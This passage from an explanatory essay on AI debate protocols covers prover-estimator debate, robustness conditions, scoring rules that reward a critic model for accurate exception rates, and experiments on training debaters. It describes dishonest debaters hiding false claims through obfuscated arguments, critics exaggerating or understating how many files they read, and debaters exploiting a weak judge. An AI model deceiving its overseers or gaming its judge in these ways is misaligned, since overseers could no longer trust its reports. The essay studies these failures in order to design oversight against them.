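In these examples the critic does little more than choose at random, which a judge could do alone. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study when a single untrusted model is enough. They point out that debate assumes two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic.

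The main condition is robustness, which means the result must stay the same if a small share of the human answers it relies on are wrong. For example, a claim of "at least 80 percent" backed by 9,000 of 10,000 labels still holds if any 1,000 labels, or 10 percent of the total, are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the answers, and the number of checks grows in proportion to one over the share of wrong answers the result can tolerate. Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, and that choosing checks by weight can be more efficient. The gain is small in this example, since a check drawn from all 10,000 files finds a harmful false label about 10 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a check drawn only from the 9,000.

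Some robustness is necessary. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-model method works for every computation, because when a result depends on every answer, the verifier must check every answer.

They also suggest making human answers more reliable by asking several people and taking the majority. If three readers each mislabel 5 percent of files, and their mistakes are independent, the majority mislabels only 0.7 percent. Taking the majority would help much less if the readers all misunderstood the refund policy in the same way.

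A critic can still help the judge label individual files correctly. If the draw chooses the double-charged customer's file, the judge may see four prompt replies and label her complaint as properly handled. A critic can then point out that she got no refund.

### Prover-estimator debate

The new protocol builds on an earlier one, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to address the obfuscated arguments problem. In this problem, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many parts that nobody can find the false part.

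Their example uses a large number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors could take more time than any computer has. Alice says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false but doesn't know which, so he cannot point to the flaw and loses under the older rules.

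In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, so he does not have to identify the false one. Alice then picks the claim where she thinks his estimate is furthest off and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns more the further off he was, but only if she got the direction right. If there are 100 ranges and one of them contains the factor, Bob can give each claim a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she can gain little from his estimates.

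A critic that exaggerates loses points under these rules. Suppose it has seen the double-charged customer and gives every complaint only a 60 percent chance of having been handled properly. The agent picks a complaint it knows was handled well and says that 60 percent is too low. The judge reads the file and agrees, so the critic loses 0.4 points. To avoid such losses, the critic must give realistic probabilities for all the files, including the ones it would rather not discuss.

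The protocol works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong. When two-thirds of papers support a claim, *ρ* is 4, because the most efficient way to overturn the majority is to make a random quarter of the supporting papers wrong. Each supporting paper then has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certainly wrong. When only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a 2 percent chance of error in each of the 50 is enough to overturn the majority, if exactly one of them is wrong and nobody knows which. Bob could then hide a large error in the conclusion by spreading it over the parts.

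This *ρ* equals fractional block sensitivity. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers found and corrected the error, then joined the paper as authors. They also co-wrote the newer protocol.

The two protocols therefore cover the same arguments, but the older guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over many questions, so it can fail on a particular one, and Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. In the newer protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The older protocol also needs an estimator whose work grows exponentially with the number of parts in each step, which rules out treating 10,000 complaints as 10,000 parts of one step. The newer one needs only the short calculation of *ρ*.

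An unstable argument loses in prover-estimator debate even if it is correct. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) regard this as acceptable for safety in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe. They note that a query without stability gets no answer. But the protocol is of little use if many important queries are unstable. Their outline needs evidence that small changes in probability rarely affect the final answer, and they leave that entry blank. For a claim about frequency, anyone can work out from the margin whether small changes would affect the answer.

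### Stating how many people would agree

Some labels are a matter of opinion, such as whether an apology was adequate. For these, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the claimant state, at each step, the probability that a human rater would answer yes. The critic may stop the debate at any step it thinks is wrong.

In their example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a 75 percent chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in that study. If the critic objects, the question goes to many raters, and the model wins if close to 75 percent of them see the flaw. One rater who sees no clear flaw doesn't refute the estimate, which already allows for a quarter of raters to disagree.

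This protocol also requires that a small shift in the raters' probabilities change the probability of the final conclusion by at most *K* times as much. The number of ratings grows with the square of *K*, and the constants in the proof are so large that even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The result therefore shows what is possible in principle rather than how to run a debate. The claimant also has to write out its whole argument, which the later protocols avoid.

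### Paying the critic for the right rate

A developer who does not want to label 10,000 files can change what the critic earns. One option is to pay it for an accurate estimate of the exception rate. The critic states a rate, *c*, the judge measures the rate in a random sample of *n* complaints, and the critic loses the square of the difference. If the true rate is *r*, its expected loss is

(*c* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*.

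The second term comes from chance in the sample and doesn't depend on the critic's answer, so the critic does best by stating the true rate. Suppose that rate is 6 percent and the sample contains 100 complaints. An answer of 6 percent has an expected loss of about 6 squared percentage points, while an answer of 40 percent has an expected loss of about 1,160. Finding the double-charged customer doesn't improve the critic's expected score unless her file helps it estimate the rate.

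Small exaggerations are harder to discourage. Saying 7 percent instead of 6 adds only 1 to the expected loss, which is too little to detect amid the random variation in any single debate, so training would need many debates to correct it. The critic also has an interest in how the judge labels the sample, so it should not argue about the sampled files after stating its rate.

The squared loss is a proper scoring rule, like the one Barnes and Christiano use for probabilities. They also concluded that a judge who cannot rely on debaters to find flaws should trust an argument only if it is small, or so robust that only many flaws could make it wrong. A frequency claim with a wide margin is robust in this way.

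A critic rewarded only for its arguments about the rate has no reason to look for the heater that caught fire. If the developer wants to hear about dangers like that, it should reward the critic separately for reporting them, and that reward should not affect the verdict on the 90 percent figure.

### Disclosing the search and allowing exceptions

Another rule would make the critic disclose how many complaints it read. The number should come from the filing system's log, because a critic rewarded for winning has an incentive to understate how many it read before finding the double-charged customer.

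Disclosure helps only if the judge uses it. A judge who still applies the one-flaw rule will reject the report even after learning that the critic read all 10,000 files, and the critic will still get the same reward.

The judge could also have a third verdict, "true with exceptions". It suits the agent's report, because the judge can accept the 90 percent figure and still tell the manager about the double-charged customer. The critic's reward for this verdict matters more than the verdict's name. A critic that gets half the reward can collect it on every accurate report that falls short of 100 percent, but a critic that gets nothing has no reason to mention the customer.

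A reasonable compromise is to give the agent its full reward for the claim and give the critic a small reward for an exception that the agent did not declare. This encourages the agent to declare its exceptions and gives the critic no reason to repeat them. The verdict should also include numbers, for example "true: an estimated 6 percent were exceptions, and the claim allows 10". Model judges often choose a side when the evidence is mixed, and numbers make it easier to see whether the judge has counted anything.

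### What experiments have covered

The guarantees for these protocols are mathematical proofs about idealised debaters. Getting real models to learn the intended behaviour is a separate problem, as Guan and Hou (2026) found in *When Debate Fails* when they trained small language models in prover-estimator debate.

The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages. Two larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The researchers trained the estimator every round to give accurate probabilities, and the prover every fifth round. Neither improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability near 50 percent.

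Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and the way models learn, and say scale is not the only cause. Their evidence against scale as the only cause is weak, because their models had only one to eight billion parameters, the debates were short, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The experiment does show that a sound set of rules is not enough if the prover cannot break a claim into relevant parts. Labelling complaints one by one avoids that difficulty because the claim is already divided into parts.

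Simpler forms of debate have done better. Kenton and colleagues reduced reward hacking on mathematics problems, as described earlier. The LessWrong post *debate with self play best of n optimization* reports higher accuracy on programming tasks, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Its debaters, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, produced several arguments, and the method kept the ones that did best with a weaker judge. This selection sometimes led debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but more rounds of debate reduced the problem. Improving both the critic and the proposer made no clear difference compared with improving only the proposer.

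None of these experiments involved a claim that can be true despite 900 exceptions. A direct test would take fairly little work. A developer could take a large set of complaints with known labels, build files with exception rates from 1 to 40 percent, and have the same agent report "at least 90 percent" on each. Under a good rule, the critic's reward would stay low for exception rates up to 10 percent and rise after that, while the one-flaw rule would make it high even at 1 percent.
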